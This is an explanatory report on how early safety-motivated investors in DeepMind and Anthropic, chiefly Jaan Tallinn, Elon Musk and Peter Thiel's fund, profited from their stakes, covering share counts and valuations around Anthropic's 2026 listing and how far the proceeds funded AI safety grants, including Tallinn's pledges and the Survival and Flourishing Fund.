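# Safety-motivated investments in DeepMind and Anthropic, and the AI safety funding they produced

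## How a safety-minded investment can pay for later grants

Several early investors in two leading artificial intelligence companies, DeepMind and Anthropic, thought that advanced AI might end in catastrophe. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype, invested in both. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, invested in Anthropic, as did Sam Bankman-Fried through his cryptocurrency exchange FTX. A safety-motivated investor is someone who buys shares in an AI company at least partly to reduce the dangers of AI. Such an investor usually hopes to influence how the company handles those dangers and to make a profit that will pay for safety work. Profit used this way is a recycled return. The shares rose enormously, and people who feared the technology grew very rich from its progress, but it is much harder to determine whether their investments made the world safer.

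Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind, a London laboratory, in 2010. Google bought it in 2014, and as Google DeepMind it now makes the Gemini models. Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in San Francisco in 2021. Anthropic makes the Claude models and listed its shares on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. It is a public benefit corporation, a type of company that must weigh a declared public purpose alongside its shareholders' profits. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), part of the filing US regulators require before a listing, gives that purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

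AI safety funding mostly pays for salaries and computing time. It supports researchers who try to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, test models for dangerous abilities, or study what happens inside a model as it works. It also covers policy research and training for newcomers to the field. AI companies fund a good deal of this work themselves, but nonprofits and university groups have little to sell and depend on grants.

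### From the purchase of shares to a grant

Whether an investor's money reaches the company depends on who sells the shares. In a primary investment, the company issues new shares and can spend the money on staff and computers. In a secondary sale, an existing holder, such as an employee, sells shares and the company receives nothing. Anthropic's listing included both. When the offering closed, Anthropic (2026) reported that it had sold 1.103 billion new shares and that existing holders had sold 23.6 million. Buyers paid $93.5 billion, of which $91.6 billion went to the company before fees and just under $2 billion to the sellers. Google, Nvidia and five other companies bought a further $26 billion of new shares privately.

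An investor who wanted the profit without financing AI development would look for secondary shares, which are bought from existing shareholders, so none of the money goes to the company. Such purchases still help the company indirectly, because demand for existing shares supports the price at which it can issue new ones, and recruiting is easier when staff can expect to sell their shares.

When a company issues new shares, existing investors own a smaller percentage of it, which is called dilution. Someone with 100 of a company's 10,000 shares owns 1% of it, but if the company issues 2,500 more, the same 100 shares are 0.8%. Dilution is not a loss in itself, since the company also receives whatever the new shareholders paid, but it means that an investor's gain can't be calculated from the company's valuation alone. Anthropic's valuation rose about 55%, from $965 billion in May 2026 to about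 $1.5 trillion at the listing price, while the price of a single share rose about 41% (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic raises $107.3bn in the biggest IPO ever*). Newly issued shares account for most of the difference. These figures cover only half a year, and an investor from 2021 has also been diluted by the earlier rounds since then.

To get cash, the holder needs a buyer and, while the company is private, usually the company's permission. The share marketplace Forge would not handle sales of Anthropic stock without Anthropic's explicit approval. A listing removes the need for permission but brings a lock-up, commonly six months, during which insiders may not sell. The lock-up is meant to keep a flood of shares from driving down the price. Months before Anthropic's listing, The Information's *Anthropic Considers Letting Shareholders Sell In IPO, Departing from SpaceX Playbook* reported that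 the company was considering longer restrictions than usual. Anthropic settled on a staggered release that runs for about a year.

According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026), current and former staff, along with directors and officers other than the founders, could sell up to 10% of their restricted holdings, some 316 million shares, from the first day of trading. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) lists the later dates: up to 303 million shares on 15 December and as many again on 5 January, then 353 million on 19 January and another 353 million on 2 February. A further 1.7 billion follow shortly after the company publishes its results for 2026. So in early December 2026, early holders still cannot sell most of their Anthropic shares on the market.

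An investor who plans to give the money away can donate the shares to a charity without selling them first. In the United States, the donor generally avoids the tax they would owe on the gain if they sold the shares, and can deduct the gift from taxable income within limits. Many donors use a donor-advised fund, a charitable account to which they give assets irrevocably and from which they later recommend grants. The organisation that runs the account can sell the shares, invest the proceeds and pay them out when the donor recommends a recipient. US law sets no deadline for these grants, so a donor can have given away a billion dollars before any research group receives money.

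A report that an investor "made" some sum for AI safety could refer to paper value, which is what an unsold stake would fetch at the current share price, or to realised value, which is the money the holder has actually received from selling. The two can differ widely. According to figures in Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *Here's who's getting the richest from Anthropic's $81 billion IPO*, each of Anthropic's founders had about $20 billion on paper the day after the listing and had sold about $280 million of shares in it. Paper value can also change quickly. The shares fell 8.5% on the second day of trading, reducing the paper value of every stake, as Dina (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each*. A very large holder would probably get less than the quoted price, because heavy selling pushes it down.

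Neither sum pays a researcher until someone makes a grant. Inquisitr's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81 billion at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026) gives the largest figure in circulation, $156 billion for philanthropy, which combines staff pledges, company matches and a new company fund. This is the value of promises to charity in general, of which AI safety is one part.

### What a later grant is worth

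The financial case for investing first and granting later fits on one line:

recycled value = I × M × s × d

Here I is the sum invested, and M is the multiple, the dollars the investor ends up with for each dollar invested, after dilution and tax. The share of those proceeds that goes to safety work is s, and d is the value of a dollar granted later relative to one granted now.

In an example with invented numbers, an investor puts in $1 million, ends with 30 times as much (M = 30), gives half of it to safety work (s = 0.5), and estimates that a dollar granted then does 30% as much good as a dollar granted at the start (d = 0.3). The recycled value is $1 million × 30 × 0.5 × 0.3 = $4.5 million. Safety groups would receive $15 million, which would do as much good as $4.5 million granted at the start. With the same s and d, investing does more good than granting the $1 million immediately whenever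 M is greater than 1 ÷ (0.5 × 0.3), or about 6.7.

People will disagree most about d. A field with a few dozen researchers may gain more from its next million than a field with thousands, partly because the early recruits train the later ones. And if dangerous systems arrive soon, money held in shares for ten years may come too late to help. Both considerations push d well below 1. But a donor who waits knows more about which research is useful and can study systems that did not exist before, and there may be more good people to fund. An investor could believe that d is above 1, though this is harder to believe for one who expects AI to advance quickly, which is presumably why the shares looked attractive.

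M should be an average that includes the failures, because an investor deciding whether to buy does not know which company will win. Estimating it from the winners alone makes it too high. Among the winners, Sound Ventures, the firm that the actor Ashton Kutcher co-founded, put $435 million into Anthropic and held a stake worth about $7 billion after the listing, according to *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026). That is a multiple of 16, on paper and before tax. To include the failures, suppose the investor in the example had one chance in five of making 30 times the money and would otherwise have lost it all. M is then 6, and the recycled value drops to $0.9 million, slightly less than the grant that the investor passed up.

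The share s that goes to AI safety depends on what the investor decides years later, when the money is available and could go to other causes. An investor who gives away nearly everything, but mainly to global health, has a low s. If s is 5% rather than 50%, the original example yields $450,000 for AI safety.

The formula measures only the value of the grants. It leaves out any influence the investor gains over the company. It also leaves out the counterfactual (what would have happened without the investment), and therefore any acceleration, meaning how much sooner the investment brought about more capable AI. A primary investment and a secondary purchase at the same price give the same result, although only the primary investment gives the company money. A result of $4.5 million is therefore a benefit from which any harms still have to be subtracted.

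### Anthropic's share price

For an investor in Anthropic, M depends mainly on when they bought their stake. The table gives selected points, and the company also raised money several times between them. Anthropic did not announce a valuation for its first two rounds.

| Date | Event | New money raised | Valuation or share price |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | First large round (Series A) | $124 million | None announced |
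| April 2022 | Series B | $580 million | None announced |
| March 2025 | Private round | $3.5 billion | $61.5 billion |
| February 2026 | Series G | $30 billion | $380 billion |
| May 2026 | Series H | $65 billion | $965 billion, or about $59 a share after the later split |
| 18 November 2026 | Listing price set | $91.6 billion, plus $26 billion placed privately | $83 a share |
| 19 November 2026 | Close of first trading day | None | $97.17 a share |

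Anthropic's first two rounds, in which the safety-motivated investors were prominent, raised $704 million. That is about 0.5% of the $141 billion the company had raised before the listing, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of its filing. But the early money arrived when Anthropic had no product to sell.

Anthropic split its Class A and Class N shares ten for one on 17 September 2026, according to a bulletin on the Chinese financial news site 东方财富网, *Anthropic：于9月17日对授权、发行及流通的A类股票和N类股票实施了10比1的股票拆分* (2026). A holder of 1,000 shares then had 10,000, each worth a tenth as much, so the total value was unchanged. Earlier share prices therefore need to be divided by ten before they are compared with later ones. The May price of about $59 in the table is calculated from the 41% rise to $83 that Stanciuc reports, and is already adjusted for the split. The unadjusted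 price would have been about $590, and comparing that with $83 would wrongly suggest that the shares had lost most of their value.

In its registration statement of 17 November, Anthropic estimated a price of $70 to $78 a share for 825 million shares. A day later, Anthropic (2026) announced a final price of $83 and a sale of 980 million shares. The underwriters, the banks that ran the sale, then used an option to buy 147 million more. Some reports leave out these extra shares and put the offering at $81 billion, while others include them and put it at $93.5 billion. Adding the private placement brings these totals to $107.3 billion and $119.5 billion.

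Reported valuations of Anthropic in its first two days of trading differ by hundreds of billions of dollars, only partly because the share price moved. The lower figures count only issued shares, meaning those that already have an owner. MarketWatch, citing the prospectus, puts the total at about 13.4 billion, made up of 7.73 billion Class A shares, which carry votes, and 5.64 billion Class N shares, which generally do not and belong mainly to business partners. At the first day's closing price, these shares were worth $1.3 trillion, the value reported in *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026). Cameron gives $1.27 trillion for the same close, which implies 13.1 billion shares. The 0.3 billion difference matches the number of shares added by the enlarged sale and the underwriters' option, so Cameron's count probably predates both. Quiroz-Gutierrez's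 figure of $1.1 trillion also counts issued shares, at the Friday afternoon price of $85.

The higher figures are "fully diluted", meaning they include shares that the company has promised but not yet issued. These include about 1.8 billion staff options and 1.1 billion other staff awards. Convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares, probably make up most of the rest. The $1.5 trillion at the listing price and Dina's $1.6 trillion at Friday's close of $88.91 both imply about 18 billion shares. The peak of more than $2 trillion that several outlets reported for the first morning almost certainly uses the same count, because it would require a price of about $111 with 18 billion shares but nearly $150 with 13.4 billion, and the stock opened at $111.50. The shares fell 13% from the opening trade to the close that day, though comparing the morning's $2 trillion with the closing $1.27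 trillion would suggest a fall of more than a third.

The choice of share count matters most when the public knows a stake only as a percentage. At Friday's close, 1% of the issued shares was worth about $11.9 billion, and 1% of the fully diluted total was worth about $16 billion. Private rounds normally use the diluted count, so $1.5 trillion is the right figure to compare with May's $965 billion. If a holder has disclosed a number of shares, it is safer to multiply that number by the share price than to work from the company's valuation.

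## The early stakes in DeepMind and its sale to Google

DeepMind's shares never traded on a stock market. Its investors were paid when Google bought the whole company in January 2014, so they have no remaining shares to value. The sums were small by later standards. Jaan Tallinn, whose fear of AI is the best documented among the investors, held about 1% of the company, worth between $4 million and $6.5 million across the range of published sale prices. The largest outside shareholder was Founders Fund, the venture capital firm of PayPal co-founder Peter Thiel. Fear of AI probably had little to do with its investment.

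### How the founders met Peter Thiel

By 2010 Thiel was already funding work on the dangers of AI. He funded the AI research of the Singularity Institute, according to a biographical note from SMU, a university in Texas. The institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), worried that a machine more intelligent than people might destroy them. Its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI researcher, hosted an annual conference called the Singularity Summit. Thiel also paid for the conference, according to LittleSis, a database of links between powerful people.

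Demis Hassabis spoke at the summit in August 2010. According to *DeepMind and Google*, Hal Hodson's 2019 history of the company for The Economist's magazine 1843, he had spent a year trying to get an invitation and gave the lecture mostly to get a minute with Thiel. His co-founder Shane Legg knew the people there. According to millicosm's *Book Review*, which draws on *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 biography of Hassabis, Legg introduced Hassabis to Yudkowsky, who introduced them both to Thiel.

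Hassabis, a former chess prodigy from London, knew that Thiel loved chess and had planned to start their conversation with it. He talked about how the bishop and the knight have the same nominal value but quite different strengths. Thiel agreed to hear a proper pitch from the three founders the next day and later invested about $2.25 million, according to Business Insider, which cited a New York Times report. Thiel first wanted the company to move to Silicon Valley, but Hassabis talked him out of it.

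People who feared AI provided the conference and the introduction. Legg, one of DeepMind's founders, shared that fear and told an interviewer in 2011 that AI was his number one risk for the century. DeepMind found its first investor through Yudkowsky's circle, though it would quite possibly have found another without their help.

### Who bought shares, and when

A young company usually takes primary investments in rounds, called Series A, Series B and so on. Companies House, the UK's official company register, does not use these labels, but it lists the date of each share issue, and DeepMind's share issues fall into three groups by date.

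| Share issues in the register | Probable round | Change on the board |
|---|---|---|
| December 2010 and February 2011 | Series A | Luke Nosek of Founders Fund joins, spring 2011 |
| December 2011 to February 2012 | Series B | Tallinn joins, January 2012 |
| March, April, June and December 2013 | Series C | None identified |

The middle column is an inference, but it matches Tallinn's own account of his part. Writers often describe him and Thiel as the two men who got DeepMind started. At the time of the sale, City A.M.'s *Google snaps up London start up in £400m deal* reported that the firm "was founded with the backing of" a group of shareholders that included Tallinn and Elon Musk. Tallinn corrected a similar claim in an online discussion, writing that he took no part in the Series A and that his investment fund joined the Series B and C, ending up with a stake of about 1%.

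The entries in the register are consistent with his account. DeepMind reported his appointment as a director on 27 January 2012, together with a share issue of 28 December 2011. It had issued its first shares a year before that. But the forms for these issues do not name the buyers, so his account is the only direct evidence of which rounds he joined and of the 1%.

The other large holders' shares are recorded in an annual return, the form on which British companies used to list their shareholders. *Peter Thiel's fund owned more shares than DeepMind's cofounders*, a Business Insider article republished by Pulse Nigeria, reports the figures from that filing. DeepMind had 16,406,358 shares when Google bought it. The percentages below are calculated from the holdings in the article.

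| Holder | Shares | Percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Founders Fund | 4,490,487 | 27.4% |
| Demis Hassabis | 3,435,605 | 20.9% |
| Mustafa Suleyman | 867,672 | 5.3% |
| Shane Legg | 736,406 | 4.5% |
| Elon Musk's trust | 505,051 | 3.1% |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 13,126 | 0.1% |

The article's opening claim, that Thiel's fund owned more than "all three" co-founders, is true only of each founder individually. Together they held 5,039,683 shares, or 30.7%. City A.M. understated the fund's stake when it called Founders Fund a small investor. Tallinn's 1% would have been about 164,000 shares, a third of Musk's holding. Most of the remaining 38% or so belonged to holders the article does not list. Other known backers include the Hong Kong venture capital firm Horizons Ventures and the entrepreneur Scott Banister.

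These percentages may be slightly inaccurate. The last annual return before the sale ran to 23 September 2013, and Companies House lists a further share issue on 2 December. If the article's count comes from that return, everyone's share was a little smaller by January. The founders may also have held options, which would have diluted the other shareholders further.

The amounts invested are harder to establish than the ownership stakes. The published figure for the initial investment is Thiel's $2.25 million. Musk invested $5 million, according to Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of him. Tallinn does not seem to have disclosed how much he invested. Thiel had stopped investing more by late 2012, according to a LessWrong *Book review* of Mallaby's biography, so the 2013 shares presumably went mostly to others.

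### How far fear of AI was the motive

Tallinn's investments were fairly clearly motivated by safety. He went into a four-hour meeting with Yudkowsky at a San Francisco airport restaurant in March 2009 as a sceptic and left taking the danger of AI seriously. He then bought shares in AI companies because he thought the technology was a threat, according to Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups*. "I want to displace money that doesn't care," he told Semafor in 2023.

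Tallinn's fears about AI almost certainly came before his investment in DeepMind, because his conversation with Yudkowsky took place more than a year before DeepMind existed and almost three years before he joined its board. Kahn (2020), in *He's worried A.I. may destroy humanity*, instead says that investing in DeepMind first gave him these fears. Semafor, which is the more reliable source on Tallinn's history and interviewed him about OpenAI, reports that he offered money for safety research there but in the end put none in. Kahn counts him among OpenAI's early backers.

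An investor who cares about safety displaces other money only if the company would otherwise have sold the same shares to someone who doesn't care about it. The company then raises the same amount and has a better shareholder. *Book review* describes DeepMind's shortage of money growing steadily more uncomfortable until it helped push the founders into selling. A company in that position probably spends a new investor's money in addition to everyone else's. Tallinn's investment could therefore have made the laboratory bigger even if his motive was exactly what he says it was.

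The evidence about Musk's motives is thinner and comes later. In June 2014, five months after the sale and after he had been paid, he told CNBC that he had invested in DeepMind to keep an eye on where AI was going, not for the return, and that he saw a potentially dangerous outcome. Isaacson gives the same motive, and a 3% holding was a reasonable price if Musk wanted to watch the laboratory. Kahn's claim that investing in DeepMind first awakened the investor's concern is more plausible for Musk than for Tallinn, because Musk met Hassabis only in 2012 and Hassabis talked to him about the danger. Musk seems to have become worried and invested at about the same time.

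It is doubtful that Thiel invested in DeepMind for safety reasons. He clearly knew the argument that AI might be catastrophic, having funded the institute that made it, but accounts of why he bought the shares suggest other motives. According to *Book review*, he liked the investment partly because hardly anyone else would have made it, and he gave up on further rounds because DeepMind had become too expensive and too mainstream. (The reviewer finds "too mainstream" a bizarre description of AI in 2012.) Someone who had invested to watch over a dangerous technology would have had more reason to stay as it attracted money and attention. Thiel behaved like a venture capitalist with unusual tastes, and unless better evidence turns up, his fund's 27% should not count as a safety-motivated investment.

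That leaves Tallinn and Musk, who together held about 4%.

### What the sale paid

Google confirmed the purchase in January 2014 but would not disclose the price. Re/code, a technology news site, put it at $400 million and described the deal as largely a talent acquisition, led personally by Google's chief executive, Larry Page (quoted in Robohub's *Google to buy artificial intelligence startup DeepMind*, 2014). A day later, Dawn's *Google buys artificial intelligence startup in UK* (2014) reported $500 million. City A.M. reported £400 million (about $660 million at the time).

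Reports of the price still differed in 2026. Sherwood News used about $400 million, while tianpan.co (2026), reviewing Mallaby's biography, gives $650 million. The early figures of £400 million and $400 million differ only in currency, so one of those reports may have had the wrong currency, though it is unclear which. Payments to keep staff could also account for part of the gap, since some reporters might include them in the price and others not.

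The table shows what each stake would have fetched at the published prices, if every share received the same amount.

| Sale price | Tallinn, about 1% | Musk, 3.1% | Founders Fund, 27.4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $400 million | $4.0 million | $12.3 million | $109 million |
| $500 million | $5.0 million | $15.4 million | $137 million |
| $600 million | $6.0 million | $18.5 million | $164 million |
| $650 million | $6.5 million | $20.0 million | $178 million |

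Tallinn's "about 1%" is rounded and could mean anything from 0.5% to 1.5%, which widens his range to between $2 million and just under $10 million. The assumption of equal payment may also be wrong. Investors in start-ups often hold shares that entitle them to their money back before others get anything, and Companies House lists a change to the rights attached to DeepMind's shares in December 2013, a month before the sale. Because the sale price was so far above what the investors had paid, such rights would probably have changed the payouts little. All the amounts are before tax.

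Musk is the only investor whose return can be roughly estimated from published figures. If he invested $5 million, as Isaacson reports, he made between 2.5 and 4 times his money within about two years. A delay that short hardly reduces the value of a grant. If a dollar granted in 2014 did 90% as much good as one granted in 2012, investing would have done more good than granting the money immediately, provided he gave at least 28% to 45% of the proceeds to safety work, depending on the sale price. That condition is easy to meet, much easier than it would be after a ten-year wait.

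The same calculation does not work for Founders Fund. Dividing $109 million by Thiel's first $2.25 million gives a multiple of nearly 50, but the fund may well have bought more shares in the second round, which would make the true multiple lower.

### From the sale to safety grants

There is good evidence that some of the sellers gave money to AI safety, but none that the money came from the DeepMind sale.

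Tallinn gave to MIRI and to the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford. He also co-founded two organisations concerned with catastrophic risks, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge and the Future of Life Institute in Massachusetts. The Cambridge centre dates from 2012, two years before the sale to Google. The Future of Life Institute began in 2014, a few months after the sale, so a connection is possible. But Tallinn had been rich since the sale of Skype. Kahn reports that by 2020 he kept most of his wealth in cryptocurrency, and cites an estimate of $900 million for his fortune in 2019. The $4 million to $6.5 million from DeepMind is well under 1% of that. His giving would very likely have looked the same if DeepMind had failed.

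In January 2015, a year after the sale, Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute for research on keeping AI beneficial. That July the institute announced its first grants, to 37 projects. The gift was large for the field at the time, but Musk was already worth billions through Tesla and SpaceX and did not need the DeepMind money to make it. He does not appear to have linked the two, although the gift is the easiest to mistake for a recycled return because it was only a little smaller than his probable proceeds. If Kahn is right about how the investment affected Musk, it may have led to the grants by making him worry about AI, rather than through the profit.

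Thiel could not give away the money that went to Founders Fund, because a venture capital firm invests mainly on behalf of others, such as pension funds and university endowments, and passes most of the profit on to them. He would have received part of the $109 million to $178 million, but the size of his share is not public. His support for the Singularity Institute began before DeepMind existed, so it cannot have come from this sale.

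Hassabis would have received $84 million to $136 million for his shares. He later became an early investor in Anthropic, according to Sherwood News, but there is no evidence of where the money he invested came from.

One can therefore estimate little more than the maximum amount of the return that was recycled into safety work. If Tallinn and Musk had given every dollar they received to safety work, the total would have been between $16 million and $27 million before tax, but none of that money can be traced to it.

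### Seats on the board

Founders Fund and Tallinn each got a seat on DeepMind's board. A seat is useful to an investor who wants to influence a company, because directors see the accounts and plans and can question the founders in private. Tallinn had that access from January 2012 until the sale two years later, although his stake was about 1% and few investors of that size get a seat.

He could not, however, outvote the founders. A DeepMind spokesperson said in an article republished by Pulse Nigeria that "the founders always held a board majority." The January 2012 appointments fit this claim. Legg and Suleyman became directors at the same time as Tallinn, and another director left, which seems to have left a board of the three founders, Nosek and Tallinn.

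The sale was the hardest test of the investors' influence. Musk did not want Google to own DeepMind. According to Isaacson, he and Nosek tried to raise the money for a rival purchase, and Musk told Hassabis that Page should not control the future of AI. Their attempt failed. Hassabis was also unenthusiastic about joining Google, according to *Book review*, but he was tired of raising money and wanted to get on with the science. Two worried shareholders with 4% between them could not offer him what Google could, and they lost their rights as shareholders once Google owned all the shares. Within days, the company reported that it had appointed a new director and that Hassabis and Suleyman had left its formal board, although both continued to run the laboratory.

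### The conditions attached to the sale

Google accepted unusual terms when it bought DeepMind. Safety was a formal condition of the purchase, according to TBPN Digest's *Sebastian Mallaby on 'The Infinity Machine'* (2026). Hodson reported in *DeepMind and Google* that the two sides signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement. If DeepMind ever built artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what a human mind can do, the agreement would give control of it to a panel called the Ethics Board rather than to Google. Hassabis has also said that Google agreed to keep DeepMind's technology out of military and intelligence work. The laboratory stayed in London.

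The investors probably deserve little credit for these terms. The founders negotiated them, and Legg, at least, had feared AI for as long as Tallinn had. Tallinn's presence on the board may have made the founders negotiate harder, but there is no good evidence either way.

The Ethics Board achieved little. Google and DeepMind never published its membership. The one meeting that journalists have described took place in August 2015 at SpaceX. Musk, a former investor, took part and so regained some access for a day, though not through his shares. DeepMind's founders evidently thought the arrangement insufficient, because they spent years seeking a more independent legal structure from Google. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that those talks had failed and that a council made up mostly of Google executives would oversee DeepMind's work. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google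 Brain, its other main AI group. It is not public whether anyone ever cancelled the 2014 agreement, but it was written to protect a separate company owned by Google, and DeepMind was no longer separate after the merger.

The military condition fared no better in practice. From 2018, Google's published AI principles ruled out weapons, but the company removed that commitment in February 2025, in an announcement that Hassabis co-signed. That December, the Pentagon gave its staff access to Google DeepMind's Gemini. The 2014 promise could be read as covering only what DeepMind had built by itself, but outsiders cannot tell without the text. Either way, the condition no longer provides the safeguard that an investor in 2012 might have hoped would last.

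Of the sale terms, only the one keeping DeepMind in London held. According to TBPN Digest's summary, Hassabis has since told Mallaby that he is succeeding as an inventor of AI but failing as its steward, because competition with China makes it so hard for one laboratory to slow down alone. Tallinn has said that "Plan A failed", referring to his AI investments in general.

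## Jaan Tallinn's stake in Anthropic

When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, Tallinn's 1% stake brought him a few million dollars. In 2021 he led the first investment round in Anthropic, and his shares may now be worth more than $15 billion. He gave away about $144 million between 2020 and 2024, much of it for AI safety. That money seems to have come mainly from cryptocurrency, and almost certainly not from his AI shares. He is not known to have turned any Anthropic shares into cash.

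### The rounds of 2021 and 2022

Tallinn met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, through MIRI long before the company existed, and the two talked regularly while Amodei was at OpenAI. During the pandemic, Tallinn heard that Amodei was leaving to start a company and contacted him immediately, according to Semafor. Tallinn would not say what they discussed. People familiar with the matter told Semafor that Amodei and his colleagues left partly because they thought OpenAI was not focused enough on safety.

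Tallinn led the $124 million round, which normally means negotiating the price and terms on behalf of the other investors and contributing one of the larger sums. Neither the terms nor his contribution is public, but he must have put in less than $124 million because others took part. In April 2022 he invested again, in the $580 million round that Bankman-Fried led. FTX supplied about $500 million of that, leaving about $80 million for everyone else. Tallinn's two investments therefore totaled less than about $204 million, and probably much less. In 2023 Semafor put his total spending on more than 100 start-ups at "more than $100 million".

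Lead investors can usually take a board seat, but Tallinn, who had sat on DeepMind's board, did not take one at Anthropic. He told Semafor that he wanted "a good representative of the things that I'm worried about", and he argued for Luke Muehlhauser, a former executive director of MIRI who worked at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Muehlhauser joined the board and left it in 2024. Tallinn reportedly had an observer's seat, which let him attend meetings but not vote. He therefore had less formal power than at DeepMind, though he probably owned a larger share of the company.

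Tallinn told Semafor that it was good to have a laboratory focused on safety, but that founding another laboratory was also "proliferation", because one more competitor might make all the laboratories move faster.

### What the shares are worth

Forbes reportedly valued the stake at $18.3 billion at the close of Anthropic's first day of trading. Cameron gives the closing price as $97.17, which implies about 188 million shares, or 18.8 million before the ten-for-one split in September. That would be about 1.4% of the 13.4 billion issued shares and just over 1% of the roughly 18 billion fully diluted shares.

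The number of shares is only as reliable as the Forbes figure, and Tallinn does not seem to have confirmed either. Anthropic did not have to publish his holding. In the United States, a company that goes public must disclose the holdings of its directors, its top executives and anyone who owns more than 5% of a class of voting shares. Even if all of Tallinn's shares carry votes, 188 million would be only 2.4% of Class A. Outsiders have to estimate how much he bought and how far later rounds diluted it, and a modest error in either could change the estimated value of his stake by billions of dollars.

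A stake of 188 million shares was worth $15.6 billion at the offering price of $83, $18.3 billion at Thursday's close and $16.7 billion at Friday's. Friday's drop of about $1.6 billion was nearly eleven times what Tallinn gave away in the five years to 2024.

If the estimate is right, Tallinn owns nearly as much of Anthropic as each of its founders does. At $85 a share, his stake would have been worth $16 billion, compared with about $20 billion for each founder's.

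Tallinn's return is very high even after counting his failures. If he had spent $200 million on start-ups, twice the minimum that Semafor reports, and lost every dollar outside Anthropic, his Anthropic shares at the first-day close would still be worth about 90 times that total. That is far above the multiple of 6.7 at which investing beat immediate giving in the earlier invented example. But it overstates what a similar investor could have expected in 2021, because it is calculated from an investment already known to have succeeded.

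### What he has sold or promised

Tallinn probably sold no shares in the offering. Existing holders sold 23.6 million shares at $83 each, for a total of $1.96 billion. The seven founders sold about $280 million each, which adds up to the same amount. Because these figures are rounded, other holders could also have sold shares, but only a few tens of millions of dollars' worth in total.

Tallinn may have sold shares privately before that, with the company's permission, and he would not have had to announce it. There is no public sign that he did, or that he has donated any shares or pledged them to charity, so for now the whole stake is best treated as paper value.

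Tallinn also does not seem to have decided what the money is for. In April 2025 a reader asked whether he had an endgame for his giving, given how soon he expected powerful AI. "No plan", Tallinn replied in *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview*. He said he was too unsure of the timing, and that even if he knew money would stop mattering in two years, it was "not obvious at all what to spend it on". His stake was then worth perhaps $1 billion, judging by Anthropic's valuation that March. It is now worth fifteen times as much, which presumably makes it harder to decide how to spend it.

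### Five years of pledged grants

In 2020, before Anthropic existed, Tallinn publicly committed in *Jaan Tallinn's Philanthropic Pledge* to give a minimum amount each year through 2024. From 2021 on, each year's minimum was the value of 20,000 ether (the currency of the Ethereum blockchain) at that year's lowest price.

| Year | Grants | Pledged minimum | Lowest price of one ether |
|---|---|---|---|
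| 2020 | $4.3 million | about $2 million | – |
| 2021 | $22 million | $14.4 million | $718.11 |
| 2022 | $23 million | $19.9 million | $993.64 |
| 2023 | $44 million | $23.8 million | $1,190.03 |
| 2024 | $51 million | $42 million | $2,100.00 |
| Total | about $144 million | about $102 million | |

These are Tallinn's own figures, from the reports he posted each spring. He counts "endpoint grants", meaning money that has reached an organisation that will use it rather than pass it on. His totals are therefore stricter than most in philanthropy, which often include money still in a donor-advised fund. However, he noted in *Jaan Tallinn's 2021 Philanthropy Overview* that $1.9 million of that year's total had gone to groups that make grants themselves, so some of it probably did not belong in the count.

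The 2020 minimum in the table is an inference. In *Jaan Tallinn's 2020 Philanthropy Overview*, Tallinn gave no dollar figure for the minimum but wrote that he had exceeded it about twofold.

Using the year's lowest price protected Tallinn from a promise he could not keep. When he posted the 2021 report in April 2022, ether was trading at nearly $3,000, so 20,000 ether were worth almost $60 million. He warned that if the price held, his usual grantmaking process could not handle that much. The price then collapsed. *Jaan Tallinn's 2022 Philanthropy Overview* gives the year's low as $993.64, which reduced his obligation to $19.9 million. He gave $23 million.

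Tallinn's grants nearly doubled in 2023. When asked about priorities after that year's report, he answered in *Jaan Tallinn's 2023 Philanthropy Overview* that slowing down "the extinction race" was most urgent, because it would allow time for more deliberate work. By then he was paying people to slow that race while owning part of Anthropic, a leading competitor in it.

### The Survival and Flourishing Fund

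Much of this money goes through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which collects applications, has outside evaluators judge them, and recommends grants for Tallinn to make. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* describes the method. Twelve evaluators, whom the fund calls recommenders, took part in the 2025 round. For every application, each recommender estimated how much good additional money would do at different levels of funding. For example, the first $100,000 might keep a small group running, while the fifth $100,000 might add little. Tallinn similarly estimated the value of letting each recommender direct more of the budget. Software then simulated many ways of dividing the money. The recommenders revised their estimates as they discussed the applications, and Tallinn could adjust the amounts at the end.

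Tallinn delegates most of the judgement but keeps the final say. The arrangement also lets a grant go ahead when only a few evaluators like it. For example, the round's main panel recommended only $46,000 for MIRI, even though two of the panel's six recommenders, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, run the organization. A separate panel of three, set up to consider work on freedom, recommended $1.56 million.

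SFF had expected to recommend between $10 million and $20 million in 2025 and ended up at $34.3 million. The freedom panel accounts for much of the excess, having recommended $14 million against an estimate of $2 million to $4 million. These were some of the largest grants:

| Recipient | Recommended | Work |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | $2.04 million | Forecasts of AI progress |
| AI Policy Institute | $1.64 million | US policy and opinion polling |
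| MIRI | $1.61 million | Warnings about superhuman AI, and research |
| SecureDNA | $1.50 million | Screening of DNA orders for dangerous sequences |
| Lightcone Infrastructure | $1.31 million | The LessWrong forum and a campus in Berkeley |
| Palisade Research | $1.13 million | Demonstrations of dangerous AI behaviour |

About $9.7 million of that money was in matching pledges, which Tallinn pays only if the recipient raises money from other donors. MIRI had to raise outside donations to claim $1.39 million of its $1.61 million. Including $0.6 million that SFF had already advanced beyond its final recommendations, the round was due to pay out between $25.2 million and $34.9 million, depending on how much of the matching money recipients could claim.

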